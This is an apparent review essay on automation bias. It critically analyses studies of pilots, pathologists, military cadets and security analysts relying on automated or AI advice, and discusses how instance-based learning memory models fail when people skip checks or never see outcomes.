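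Research on the problem began with aircraft cockpits. In the 1990s, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, had pilots of airline-style "glass cockpits" fly scenarios in which the automation could lead them to make omission and commission errors. Holding pilots accountable made no significant difference. However, the researchers found afterwards that pilots who felt accountable checked the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. This may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

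Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick then tested 80 students on a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the students with the aid had a far lower response rate than those who had only the instruments. This kind of group comparison shows that an aid can make people worse at a task, but not which individuals would have been right without it. Several recent experiments therefore record each person's own judgement before showing the advice.

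### Pathologists who reversed a correct judgement

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue. Each expert judged 20 images alone and judged them again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half the images in each round came with a 10-second countdown. The researchers used real estimates from a working detection model, which was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

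Direct DNA sequencing requires a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true figure. They recorded automation bias when an expert was correct without the AI but incorrect after seeing an incorrect AI estimate. For example, if the true figure was 35%, an expert who estimated 30% alone and 20% after seeing an AI estimate of 15% would count as a case. An expert who went from 60% to 30% on an image with 60% tumour cells would not, because both answers are above the cut-off.

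This happened in 38 of the 560 judgements made with the AI, or about 7%. In another 29, experts changed a wrong judgement to a correct one after correct advice. Changes that matched the AI's advice therefore crossed the cut-off in the wrong direction more often than in the right one. But the AI reduced the average error of the estimates from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

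The 7% understates how persuasive wrong advice was, because the 560 judgements include those where the AI was right. If the AI was on the correct side of the cut-off for every image it judged accurately, experts received wrong advice in at most about 280 judgements, and the rate would be at least 14%.

Some of the reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI. Estimates of the percentage of tumour cells are known to vary widely, and someone who judges a borderline image twice may, by chance, give an estimate above 25% one time and below it the other. A control group that judged the images twice without any advice would have shown how often that happens.

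### Time pressure, experience and confidence

Experts reversed a correct judgement in 19 cases with the countdown and 19 without it. In those cases, the average error was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues interpret the larger error as more severe automation bias, but with so few cases and errors that varied by about 20 points, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

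There is better evidence that time pressure increased reliance on the AI in general. Rosbach and colleagues measured how far each estimate had moved:

Reliance = |aided − unaided| / (|aided − AI's| + |aided − unaided|)

A score of 0 means the expert's estimate didn't change, and 1 means the expert adopted the AI's figure. The average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. But the formula ignores the direction of the change, so an expert who estimated 30% alone, saw an AI estimate of 50% and then answered 20% would score 0.25 for reliance despite moving away from the advice.

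Someone with two equally good, independent estimates should give each of them half the weight, so a score of about 0.5 isn't in itself a sign of bias.

More experienced experts relied less on the AI. Reliance fell by 0.06 for each step up a four-level scale of experience, so the model predicts a difference of 0.18 between experts with under 5 years and those with over 15. Only two participants were in the lowest group. Experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates also relied slightly less on the AI, while those more confident in their aided estimates relied on it more. That last result could mean confidence in the AI's support encourages reliance, or just that people feel surer of an answer when the AI agrees with it.

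These figures combine good and bad advice, so they don't show that experienced pathologists were better at rejecting wrong advice. Rosbach and colleagues point out that experienced pathologists might also ignore advice that would have helped.

### Cadets, the public and easy identifications

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's, based on the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

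The error analysis covers the five easier rounds, in which participants could see all the features they needed to check the advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer that the AI gave in 3.9% of the easier rounds with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the public.

Kahn and colleagues then ran a regression on only the easy rounds where the AI was wrong, adjusting for age, sex, accuracy in practice rounds, background in AI and attitudes to AI. The estimated rates of following the wrong advice were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. These are about twice the raw rates because the AI was wrong in about half the rounds. The coefficient for West Point was −0.94, so the odds of following wrong advice were about 61% lower for cadets than for the public. None of the other variables had a significant effect.

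Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI explain the difference, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The regression doesn't support knowledge of AI as the explanation, since background in AI had no detectable effect. The two groups also took part at different times, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were much more familiar.

The cadets were also much better at the task. They identified 77% of aircraft correctly in the practice rounds, while the public identified 52%, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has little to lose by accepting an AI's answer, so some of the public's switching may have been sensible. The regression adjusts for practice accuracy, but five practice rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

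The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of easy rounds, which Kahn and colleagues interpret as a widespread aversion to algorithms. But the AI was right in only about half of those rounds, so 45% of all easy rounds is about 90% of the easy rounds with correct advice. The figure seems to include everyone who didn't switch, and many of them must have already given the right answer, which means they agreed with the AI.

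### Too little use of a good alarm

*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Rebecca Wiczorek and Joachim Meyer, 2019) gives clearer evidence of underuse. Eighty students looked at pictures of bars and decided from their length whether each one represented a faulty product. Half the products were faulty. After doing the task alone, each student did it with one of two alarm systems. Both systems showed either a red "sort out" message or a green "pass" message, but one system's messages were right 90% of the time and the other's 70%. Everyone learned the results of their decisions during training, but only half continued to receive this feedback in the main test.

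Working alone, the students told faulty products from good ones with a d′ of 1.8, lower than the good alarm's and higher than the poor one's. Wiczorek and Meyer measured compliance as how much less evidence people needed to reject a product after a red message, and reliance (in the narrow sense) as how much more they needed after a green one.

We can work out how large these shifts should be if the alarm's errors are unrelated to the person's:

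Ideal shift = ln(p / (1 − p)) / d′

Here p is the probability that the message is right, and d′ is the person's own sensitivity. For the good alarm, the formula gives ln(9) / 1.8, or about 1.2. The table compares the ideal shift with the shift people made.

| | Good alarm, feedback | Good alarm, no feedback | Poor alarm, feedback | Poor alarm, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′ of the alarm alone | 2.6 | 2.6 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
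| d′ of person and alarm together | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Compliance | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Reliance (narrow sense) | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Ideal shift | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Without feedback, people gave the good alarm only about half to two thirds of the weight it deserved, and did not do significantly better than they had alone. With feedback, they gave it about the right weight and did much better, although they would have done slightly better still by obeying every message.

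More surprisingly, people did worse with the poor alarm than alone, whether or not they had feedback. Wiczorek and Meyer conclude that people should have ignored it, but by the calculation above, people gave it roughly the right weight. They may have looked at the products less carefully once they had help, which would be a form of automation bias that can't be seen in their agreement with the alarm. They may also have grown tired, since the main test had 200 products and the unaided test only 60.

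Wiczorek and Meyer found no support for their hypothesis that people use an alarm when they trust it more than they trust themselves. People trusted the good alarm about as much as themselves, although it was clearly better than they were. They trusted the poor alarm less than themselves but still used it. Self-confidence didn't predict use of the alarm. Trust after training was modestly correlated with later reliance (r = 0.31), but this correlation combines data from both alarms, so part of it may reflect that people trusted and used the better one more.

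Feedback didn't work by raising trust, either. The article's abstract reports an increase in trust, but its results show no significant effect. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest instead that people treat an aid as a teammate, so they feel they should both listen to it and contribute themselves.

### Security analysts and wrong verdicts

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested one of Microsoft's own products on 167 professional security analysts. Each analyst classified 25 emails that employees had reported as suspicious. One group worked without AI. Another saw an AI agent's verdicts and explanations, with the emails it labeled malicious first in the queue. A third group received the emails in the same order but didn't know an AI was involved.

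The agent made no mistakes on the emails in the study, so Bono created some by changing some of its verdicts and writing a plausible explanation for each false verdict. Each analyst's queue contained one malicious email labeled harmless and one harmless email labeled malicious.

| Agent's verdict | Analysts' decision | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not malicious", wrong | Missed the malicious email | 46% | 17% |
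| "Malicious", wrong | Flagged the harmless email | 54% | 48% |
| "Not malicious", right | Cleared the harmless email | 86% | 65% |
| "Malicious", right | Flagged the malicious email | 88% | 82% |

False reassurance misled analysts far more than false warnings did. The 29-point difference for malicious emails was statistically significant, but the 6-point difference for harmless ones was not. Bono concludes that analysts don't simply accept the agent's verdict when it calls an email malicious. But each person saw only one such email, so the data are compatible with anything from a 13-point decrease in false alarms to a 25-point increase.

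Some of the 29 points may come from the order of the emails. Analysts with the AI saw the misjudged malicious email among 19 harmless ones, after the more suspicious emails, while analysts without AI saw all the emails in random order. Bono could have separated the effect of the order from that of the verdicts by comparing analysts who saw the verdicts with analysts who had the same order without verdicts, but the published comparison uses only the group without AI as the baseline.

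Even if the verdicts caused the whole increase, analysts may have been right to rely on them. Bono told them that 95% of "not malicious" verdicts were correct, or 19 in every 20. At the rates in the table, seeing 20 such verdicts would lead an analyst to clear about 4 more harmless emails and miss about 0.3 more malicious ones. That is a net benefit unless a miss is more than about 14 times as bad as a false alarm. Analysts earned 4 points for catching a malicious email and 1 for clearing a harmless one, so under the study's scoring they gained from relying on the verdicts.

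Bono uses the results to support the product's normal practice of not showing analysts the emails that the agent considers harmless. He argues that analysts would mostly agree with the agent anyway. But analysts who saw a false "not malicious" verdict still caught the malicious email 54% of the time, and they could not catch any of these emails if the product hid them.

### Confidence displays and explanations

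An explanation might help an analyst notice that a verdict is wrong, or just make the verdict more convincing. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews the human evidence as background to an experiment on language models. It reports that explanations can increase overreliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone.

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) tested four kinds of explanation on 12 security analysts and 12 students. Each person judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each kind.

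| Explanation | Correct decisions | Trust (0–100) | Changed their first judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence level | 65% | 54 | 12% |
| Written reason | 71% | 63 | 18% |
| What would change the verdict | 78% | 71 | 19% |
| Confidence level, with optional written reason | 82% | 78 | 23% |

People were most accurate when they saw a confidence level and could open a written reason. Explanations of what would change the verdict, such as "if the source IP were not in a known threat list", made people nearly as accurate but took more time and effort. Novices sometimes accepted written reasons without questioning them.

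These results come from people, but they provide little evidence about automation bias. Rajhans doesn't report separate results for alerts where the AI was wrong, and the study had no condition without an explanation. Rajhans calls the changes of judgement "justified", but the definition includes any change, for better or worse. The measure of "trust calibration" is a questionnaire on which a higher score means more trust, not necessarily better-placed trust.

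In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) also observed people, not all of them security analysts, as they worked through a sequence of simulated alerts with an AI that was sometimes misleading. Participants were more likely to accept assertive recommendations than hedged ones, and a run of high-confidence recommendations made them shift faster towards accepting the AI's output with little scrutiny. The article doesn't give the number of participants or the size of these effects.

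Malamas and Koutras also report that participants who saw misleading recommendations early kept overriding the AI after it improved. This would fit what the COBALT simulations predict about early failures. However, Malamas and Koutras state that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order with the same AI behaviour. If so, everyone saw the same early errors, and any difference between participants must lie in how they reacted to those errors.

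By contrast, Chowdhury and Tanvir tested confidence displays only on simulated analysts who followed fixed rules. With one of their two detectors, switching from the basic display to the recommended one reduced missed attacks from 23,693 to 2,286 but raised false alarms from 12,959 to 20,396.

### Proposals for reducing the bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that evidence of automation bias in work with generative AI has accumulated since the previous edition in January 2025. The remedies it lists include making people more accountable for their decisions, varying their tasks to keep them engaged, and running "reliance drills", which test whether staff depend too much on an AI. A security team might base a drill on Bono's altered verdicts, with a supervisor adding a few cases whose verdicts are known to be wrong and checking who catches them.

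The evidence for accountability is weaker, since the 1990s attempt to make pilots accountable had no significant effect. People can also be asked to decide before they see the AI's recommendation, which *Trusting the Tool* lists among the measures that reduce overreliance, but this loses much of the time the aid saves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises the same difficulty about any measure that makes people work without AI, because convenience is often why they use it.

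Tilbury and Flowerday (2024), in *The Rationality of Automation Bias in Security Operation Centers*, recommend training analysts in how their automated systems work and regularly appraising the systems' performance. These are principles for adopting automation, which they don't test in an experiment. Training may also need to preserve the skills analysts use to check a verdict. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* highlights a study from the report in which clinicians' tumour detection rate in colonoscopies was 6% lower after several months of working with AI.

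### How the definition changes the rate

The published rates range from 4% to 46%, largely because the studies count different things.

| Study | What counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues | Correct judgement alone, wrong judgement with wrong advice | All judgements with AI | 7% |
| Kahn and colleagues, cadets | Switch to wrong AI advice | All easy rounds with AI advice | 3.9% |
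| Kahn and colleagues, cadets | Switch to wrong AI advice | Easy rounds with wrong AI advice | 8.3% (adjusted) |
| Bono | Malicious email missed after a wrong verdict | All wrong "not malicious" verdicts | 46% (17% without AI) |

A third possible denominator is the number of rounds in which a cadet was right at first and the AI was wrong, since only in those rounds could the advice turn a correct answer into a wrong one. If cadets were right at first in 77% of easy rounds, as in practice, their rate on this measure would be about 10%. On the same assumption, the public's rate would be about 35%, because they were right much less often at first. The gap between the groups would then be about 25 percentage points on this measure, compared with 5 on another, although both measures describe the same behaviour.

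Bono's 46% includes analysts who would have missed the email anyway. Subtracting the 17% who missed it without AI gives an estimated AI effect of 29 percentage points. Rosbach and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only cases where the person's judgement was correct before the advice, but they have no comparable figure for how often people change their minds without advice. They cite reviews in which clinicians reversed correct judgements after wrong advice in 6% to 11% of cases, and in which wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. These figures are compatible because the first is a share of cases and the second is an increase in risk.

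None of these rates measures whether people skipped a check, which is what defines automation bias. The pathology study's measure would count Singh and colleagues' simulated agents as biased when they abandoned correct verdicts, even though they did so after consulting more evidence. An analyst who accepted every verdict without checking would score zero as long as the verdicts were right. A study of alert triage could measure skipped checks more directly by logging which evidence analysts open before they decide. Asking them afterwards would be less reliable, since the pilots in the 1990s experiment tended to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared.

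## Where automation bias breaks the memory models' assumptions

An analyst who accepts a verdict without opening the logs doesn't see their contents and may never learn whether the verdict was right. An IBL model that works from the full case file would store both the log contents and the correct verdict. None of the experiments described so far both fitted a memory model to people's behavior and recorded which checks they skipped, so how automation bias affects these models is partly an inference from other tasks.

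### Cues that nobody looks at

IBL models assume that the person looked at the cues the modeller chose. That assumption can determine the prediction, as it did for severity in the worked example with three past escalations.

People ignore cues even when there are few of them. In *CoAX*, 20 students thought aloud while predicting how an AI would classify cases with five attributes, such as the acidity and alcohol content of a wine. They tended to settle on one or two attributes and disregard the rest. In a larger study, some participants also saw how important each attribute had been to the AI's decision. A strategy that ignored this information best described 22% to 35% of their test sessions, depending on the dataset.

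This is evidence of selective attention but not of automation bias, because the participants had no advice to accept. An analyst who accepts a verdict without reading further probably uses even fewer cues, perhaps only the verdict.

### Feedback that depends on checking

An IBL model learns from the outcome of each choice, but an analyst who doesn't check an alert often doesn't see the outcome. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with AI assistants that were always right, always wrong or right half the time. With feedback after each conversation, people went along with the consistently correct assistant 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they went along with the correct one 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%. In *Learning from an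 Unknown DGP* (2026), people received AI recommendations without feedback and also showed no learning overall.

People also miss feedback that is in front of them. In *The ubiquity of selective attention in the processing of feedback*, Dolguikh, Tracey and Blair (2021) analysed eye movements from six category-learning datasets. Participants increasingly skipped the feedback as the tasks went on, although models of category learning assume that people take in all of it.

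When people don't learn the outcome of a decision, they may store in memory whichever outcome they consider most likely. *What is coded into memory in the absence of outcome feedback?* (2010) reports three experiments that support this idea, called "constructivist coding". Someone who acts on an alert because they believe it would therefore remember the decision as a success.

Suppose that 70% of an aid's alerts are right. An analyst acts on all of them, checks a random 20%, and stores every unchecked alert as a success. If all memories have equal weight:

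Remembered reliability = (0.2 × 0.7) + (0.8 × 1) = 0.94

An analyst who dismisses every alert, checks 20% and stores the rest as false alarms makes the opposite error:

Remembered reliability = (0.2 × 0.7) + (0.8 × 0) = 0.14

| Share of alerts checked | Remembered reliability, acts on every alert | Remembered reliability, dismisses every alert |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 70% |
| 50% | 85% | 35% |
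| 20% | 94% | 14% |
| 5% | 98.5% | 3.5% |
| 0% | 100% | 0% |

At 20% checking, the two analysts' estimates of the same aid differ by 80 percentage points, because they assumed four fifths of the outcomes they remember instead of checking them. Better choices about which alerts to check can correct only part of this error. Even if every check fell on a wrong alert, the analyst who acts on everything would find 20 errors in 100 alerts and still remember the aid as 80% reliable.

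The second kind of error matters more for a typical IDS. In the earlier base-rate example, about 9% of alerts were real. An analyst who dismissed the alerts, checked 20% of them and remembered the rest as false alarms would remember only 1.8% of all alerts as real. Investigating an alert would then seem worthwhile only if a missed attack cost at least about 56 times as much as an investigation, when the true threshold is 11 times.

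These calculations assume that people fill in outcomes for automated alerts as they did in the laboratory tasks, which the three experiments did not test. The effect on decisions may also be small. *Constructivist Coding* reports that selective feedback did not impair people's performance, which is possible because a distorted memory can still lead to the right choice. In the COBALT search task, the fast aid was the better choice whenever its reliability was above about 58%, so an analyst who remembered 94% instead of 70% would still choose correctly. But if the aid's reliability fell to 50%, the same analyst would come to remember 90% and would keep choosing it.

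### Outcomes that are wrong in memory

Even when people check an alert, they can remember the wrong outcome. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool while searching for information with a chatbot, but some people who trusted the chatbot checked its answers by asking it again. If half of the analyst's checks in the example were like this and always confirmed the alert, remembered reliability would rise from 94% to 97%.

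People can also misremember outcomes. In an experiment reported in *Revisiting the Plausibility Effect in Remembering Truth and Falsity*, people tried to recall whether feedback had marked statements as true or false. When they had to guess, they tended to guess "true" for plausible statements and "false" for implausible ones. Someone who expects an aid to be right might similarly remember one of its errors as a success, though the experiment did not involve an aid.

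### Trust that comes before experience

In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people relied heavily on the AI from the start and relied on it less only when they saw evidence of errors. In the first experiment, the assistant that later proved consistently correct persuaded people in 80% of disagreements in the first conversation, before it had any track record. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 22 of 63 people said after a short session with a literature-review tool that they would accept its summaries and reports without checking them further. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021), based on experiments with over 1,100 people, identifies people's prior beliefs about how well a source suits the task as a key influence on whether they take its advice.

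An IBL model can represent a tool's reputation with starting instances, which Lebiere and colleagues used to represent what people could learn from the COBALT instructions. With a decay of 0.5 and a temperature of 1, one starting instance has about 0.5% of the total weight after 100 alerts with known outcomes. If people don't learn the outcomes, however, no new instances reduce its weight. Under constructivist coding, people would fill in the missing outcomes according to the tool's reputation, so every unchecked alert would strengthen that reputation.

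Starting instances are less suited to representing orders. If hospital policy requires a nurse to follow every sepsis warning, the nurse may do so regardless of what they remember about past warnings.

### Acting without deciding

The models also assume that the person compares the options. Someone who closes alerts by habit may not, although the models can imitate this habit through inertia, which repeats the previous choice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly assumes, in setting a standard for good reliance, that people can make their own prediction and that they consult the AI before deciding. It argues that reliance is hard to conceive of without these conditions.

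Silence is a bigger problem for the models than habit. People have to decide how to respond to an alert, but when the machine is silent they may make no decision for a model to store. In the earlier base-rate example, the detector was silent for 98,902 events and missed one attack. A modeller could store each silence as a choice to do nothing, but the analyst probably didn't experience each one as a choice.

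There is little direct evidence on how often people act without deciding. The participants in *The Decision to Verify* who accepted answers unchecked may have considered checking and decided it wasn't worth the effort.

### When the tool changes

Selective checking makes changes in the aid's reliability look smaller. If the aid's reliability falls from 90% to 50%, an analyst who checks 20% of alerts and assumes the rest are right will eventually remember a fall from 98% to 90%, a fifth of the real change.

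A modeller who assumed that the analyst saw every outcome would mistake this for slow learning. Suppose the analyst moves their estimate 10% of the way towards each outcome they see, but sees only one in five and ignores the rest. The estimate then moves an average of 2% of the way per outcome, so the modeller would infer a learning rate of about 2%. If the analyst checked 60% of alerts in a quieter month, the effective rate would rise to 6% and the fitted model would adapt too slowly. The analyst could also look much like the people in the ship experiments who seemed not to learn, but for a different reason.

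Missing outcomes can't explain every failure of this kind. The parameters Aggarwal and colleagues fitted to the intrusion-detection game did not carry over to new conditions, even though players saw every outcome.

### Good predictions until the first error

Suppose an analyst acts on 50 alerts in a row without reading the logs, and all 50 are real. The logs contain clear signs of an attack each time, so a model that assumes the analyst reads them predicts that the analyst will act, and it is right all 50 times. The 51st alert is false, which is clear from the logs. The model predicts that the analyst will dismiss it, but the analyst acts on it as usual.

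The model predicted 98% of the choices correctly but failed on the only one that could reveal automation bias. A careful analyst who read every log would have made the same first 50 choices, so refitting the model to those choices could not distinguish that analyst from one with automation bias.

The model's next predictions may also be wrong. It stores the failure and predicts that the analyst will rely on the aid less, but the analyst may not know that anything went wrong. Lebiere and colleagues expect that people who don't notice an attack on an aid will choose the aid as often as before, while the positive predictive power of their choices falls. In COBALT itself, failures were hard to miss.

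A different model might have correctly predicted that the analyst would act on the 51st alert, but that wouldn't make acting on it appropriate. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) distinguishes two standards for appropriate reliance, neither of which depends on whether a model predicted the choice. Under the outcome-graded standard, people should accept advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Under the strategy-graded standard, which the paper prefers, they should defer to an AI when they can expect it to do better than they would, so accepting a wrong alert can be part of a good strategy.

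*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) gives the example of an AI that is fully right 80% of the time, partly right 10% and wrong 10%. If overreliance is measured by counting accepted errors, with partly right answers as half an error, a person who always accepts the AI's answers scores 0.15, even if always accepting is the best strategy.

Biswas prefers to measure regret, the value people lose by not making the best available choice. Regret and overreliance can rank situations differently. In Biswas's simulations of hard tasks, a good AI led to less overreliance than a poor one (0.12 compared with 0.28) but more regret (0.44 compared with 0.17), because people deferred too much to the good AI, while those with the poor one had no good alternative.

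### Storing expectations

One possible fix is for the model to store the outcome the person expected whenever they don't see the actual one. The insider attack model already stored expectations, but in addition to outcomes rather than in place of them. The table compares three ways of treating unchecked alerts. In this example, the aid is 70% reliable, and the analyst starts with one memory of a success, acts on every alert and checks 20% of them. All memories have equal weight.

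| What the model stores for an unchecked alert | Average remembered reliability after 100 alerts |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 71% |
| The current expectation | 83% |
| A success | 94% |

If the analyst stores the expectation, the estimate eventually falls to 70%, but slowly, because four in five new memories repeat what the analyst already believed. The evidence for constructivist coding favours the last row, since people stored the most likely outcome, not a probability. The three versions differ enough that an experiment could tell them apart by asking people to estimate the aid's reliability after 100 alerts.

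### Making checking a choice

A model could also treat checking as an option that takes effort. The simulated people in Biswas's model can solve a problem alone, accept an AI's answer unchecked, or verify it. They learn whether the AI was right only when they verify. When they accept an answer unchecked, they store a weaker memory that tends to be too favourable to the AI.

If we leave out partly right answers, the advantage of verifying over accepting is:

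Value of checking = (believed chance that the AI is wrong × chance that a check corrects it) − cost of checking

Choices are partly random. With Biswas's default setting, the odds of verifying instead of accepting are e^(10 × value of checking).

Combining this rule with the selective feedback calculation shows how skipping checks can lead a person to keep skipping them. Suppose the AI is wrong 30% of the time and a right answer is worth 1. A check corrects 64% of errors, because the person notices 80% of them and then finds the right answer for 80% of those. The table gives the share of answers that a person checks once their habits have settled, ignoring the option of working alone.

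| Cost of checking | Person remembers the true error rate | Person stores unchecked answers as successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 48% | 15% |
| 0.1 | 72% | 48% |

The person in the last column remembers fewer errors because they check less, which leads them to check even less. At the higher cost, they end up remembering the AI as about 95% reliable.

Halving the effort of verification triples their checking in this calculation, but making verification easier had a much smaller effect in Biswas's simulations, where people could also see their peers accepting answers unchecked. Reducing the effort by three quarters raised the share of verified answers only from 4% to 12% and did not reduce regret. Making other people's verification highly visible raised the share to almost 100%. Biswas concludes that easier verification can't overcome the social pull towards accepting answers.

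*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites a finding that people rely on an AI more when its output is hard to check. But Biswas did not fit the model to human data and presents the results as hypotheses. Aggarwal and colleagues suggest testing an IBL model on alerts that defenders can verify by looking up more information, which would show whether the same memories can predict both checking and defending.

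This repair lets the model predict skipped checks. But it still treats skipping as the result of weighing advantages and disadvantages, so it doesn't cover people who act without deciding.

### Learning which cues matter

In standard IBL models, every cue usually has the same weight. *Modeling Attention during Dimensional Shifts with Counterfactual and Delayed Feedback* (Malloy, Seow and Gonzalez, 2025) instead weights each cue by its mutual information with the outcome, or how much knowing the cue reduces uncertainty about the outcome. The model calculates the weights from its memories each time it makes a choice.

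Simulations compared the memory model with learned weights to a standard instance-based learning (IBL) model and two reinforcement-learning models. The options had features such as colour and shape. Choosing an option with one particular feature value, such as red, gave a 75% chance of a reward, compared with 25% for the other options. Halfway through the 100 trials, the valuable feature value changed, either to another colour or to a shape. People find the change to a shape harder at first. With immediate feedback, only the model with learned weights reproduced this difference.

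Skipped checks would distort the learned weights. Suppose that half of an aid's alerts come from a sensor that is always right and half from one that is right 40% of the time. The aid is right 70% of the time overall, and knowing which sensor produced an alert provides about 0.40 bits of information about whether the alert is right. An analyst who checks 20% of alerts and stores the rest as successes would remember the sensors as 100% and 88% reliable. In those memories, knowing the sensor provides only about 0.06 bits, so the model would give it much less weight than it should.

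That might match what a biased analyst does, which would help prediction. But an analyst may also neglect a cue because it takes three clicks to open, and mutual information doesn't measure that effort.

### Late and missing feedback

Malloy and colleagues also simulated delayed feedback by showing the model only its total reward after every ten choices. They predict that delay will increase the difference between the two kinds of change but have not yet tested this on people. Lebiere and colleagues likewise leave delayed feedback to future work, although they note that people who control machines remotely may get information about failures late or never.

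In the simulations, every reward eventually counted towards a total. In an alert queue, an analyst might learn of a missed attack months later and never learn the outcomes of most other alerts they dismissed. A model therefore needs separate rules for outcomes that arrive late and outcomes that never arrive. For a late outcome, the modeller has to decide whether the analyst corrects the old memory or forms a new one, which would carry more weight because it is more recent.

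The third kind of feedback in the simulations was counterfactual, which means the model also received the outcomes that the other options would have produced. A security team could provide something similar by investigating a random sample of the alerts that analysts didn't check and telling the analysts the results. If this covered another 20% of alerts, remembered reliability would fall from 94% to 88% for the analyst who acts on everything and rise from 14% to 28% for the one who dismisses everything.

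### Mixing memory with other strategies

The 2026 *CoAX* model goes furthest in dropping the assumption that everyone reasons the same way. After the think-aloud study, a later CoAX study collected decisions from 335 people, who again predicted an AI's output for cases with five attributes. Some saw no explanation, some saw how important each attribute was, and others saw an attribution, which showed how strongly each attribute counted for or against each answer.

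The model offers several strategies, most of which draw on remembered cases:

- Compare the case with past ones on a few attributes that generally distinguish the two answers.
- Compare it on the attributes that the explanation marks as most important for this case.
- Work out which answer each attribute favours and add up the scores.
- Look for patterns in the importance scores and ignore the attributes' values.
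- Guess at random.

For each session of 18 test decisions, the researchers chose the strategy and parameter values that best described the person's answers. Random guessing best described the answers of 14.2% of participants. Almost everyone who could see attributions added them up, but only 32% to 65% kept using that strategy when the attributions were gone.

The next table compares CoAX with the best of three machine-learning models. The first two rows show the typical probability that each model assigned to a person's actual answer, converted from the published fit scores. Guessing would give 50%. The last two rows show the BIC, where lower is better.

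| | No explanation | Importance | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoAX, typical probability | 63% | 68% | 73% |
| Best machine-learning model, typical probability | 56% | 55% | 65% |
| CoAX, BIC | 26.0 | 25.8 | 25.7 |
| Best machine-learning model, BIC | 26.7 | 27.0 | 21.3 |

CoAX described people's answers better in all three conditions, but once BIC accounts for its flexibility, it is only slightly better in the first two and worse in the third. The published table still highlights CoAX's score as the best in the third. These scores also measure how well the model fits the same answers that the researchers used to choose its settings. Identifying a person's strategy from one session and using it to predict their answers in the next would be a stronger test.

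CoAX predicts what people think an AI will answer, not whether they will follow that answer. The researchers suggest extending it to reliance by also modelling what people believe the right answer is, and note that people's strategies might change with the task. For alerts, it would be natural to add a strategy of accepting the verdict without looking at anything else. A modeller couldn't tell from the 50 correct alerts in the earlier example which analysts were using this strategy, and would need some wrong verdicts or a log of what each analyst opened.

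### Failures of theory and failures of record

Some of these assumptions fail because the data don't record what the person saw. IBL theory concerns the person's own experience, so a model has the wrong instances if it stores logs the analyst didn't read, outcomes they didn't see, or the true result of a check they got wrong. Eye tracking and logs of which evidence was opened could correct much of this without changing the theory. They could also correct a fitted learning rate that reflects how often someone checks rather than how fast they learn. Leaving out a "check" option is a separate problem, but the theory can accommodate one.

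Other breaks come from gaps in the theory itself. A perfect record of what the analyst saw still wouldn't show which outcome they fill in when they see none, whether expectations later change what they remember, or when they follow a habit or an order instead of consulting memory. The model poorly matched defenders' responses to alerts in the intrusion-detection game, but the researchers had not fitted it to those responses, so this mismatch doesn't clearly belong to either group.

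An experiment could help separate the two by revealing the outcomes of a random sample of unchecked alerts. If people's estimates of the aid's reliability then became more accurate and their choices changed to match, missing outcomes would have been the main problem. If their estimates became accurate but they kept accepting alerts they had good reason to check, a better record of their experiences would not be enough to predict what they do.
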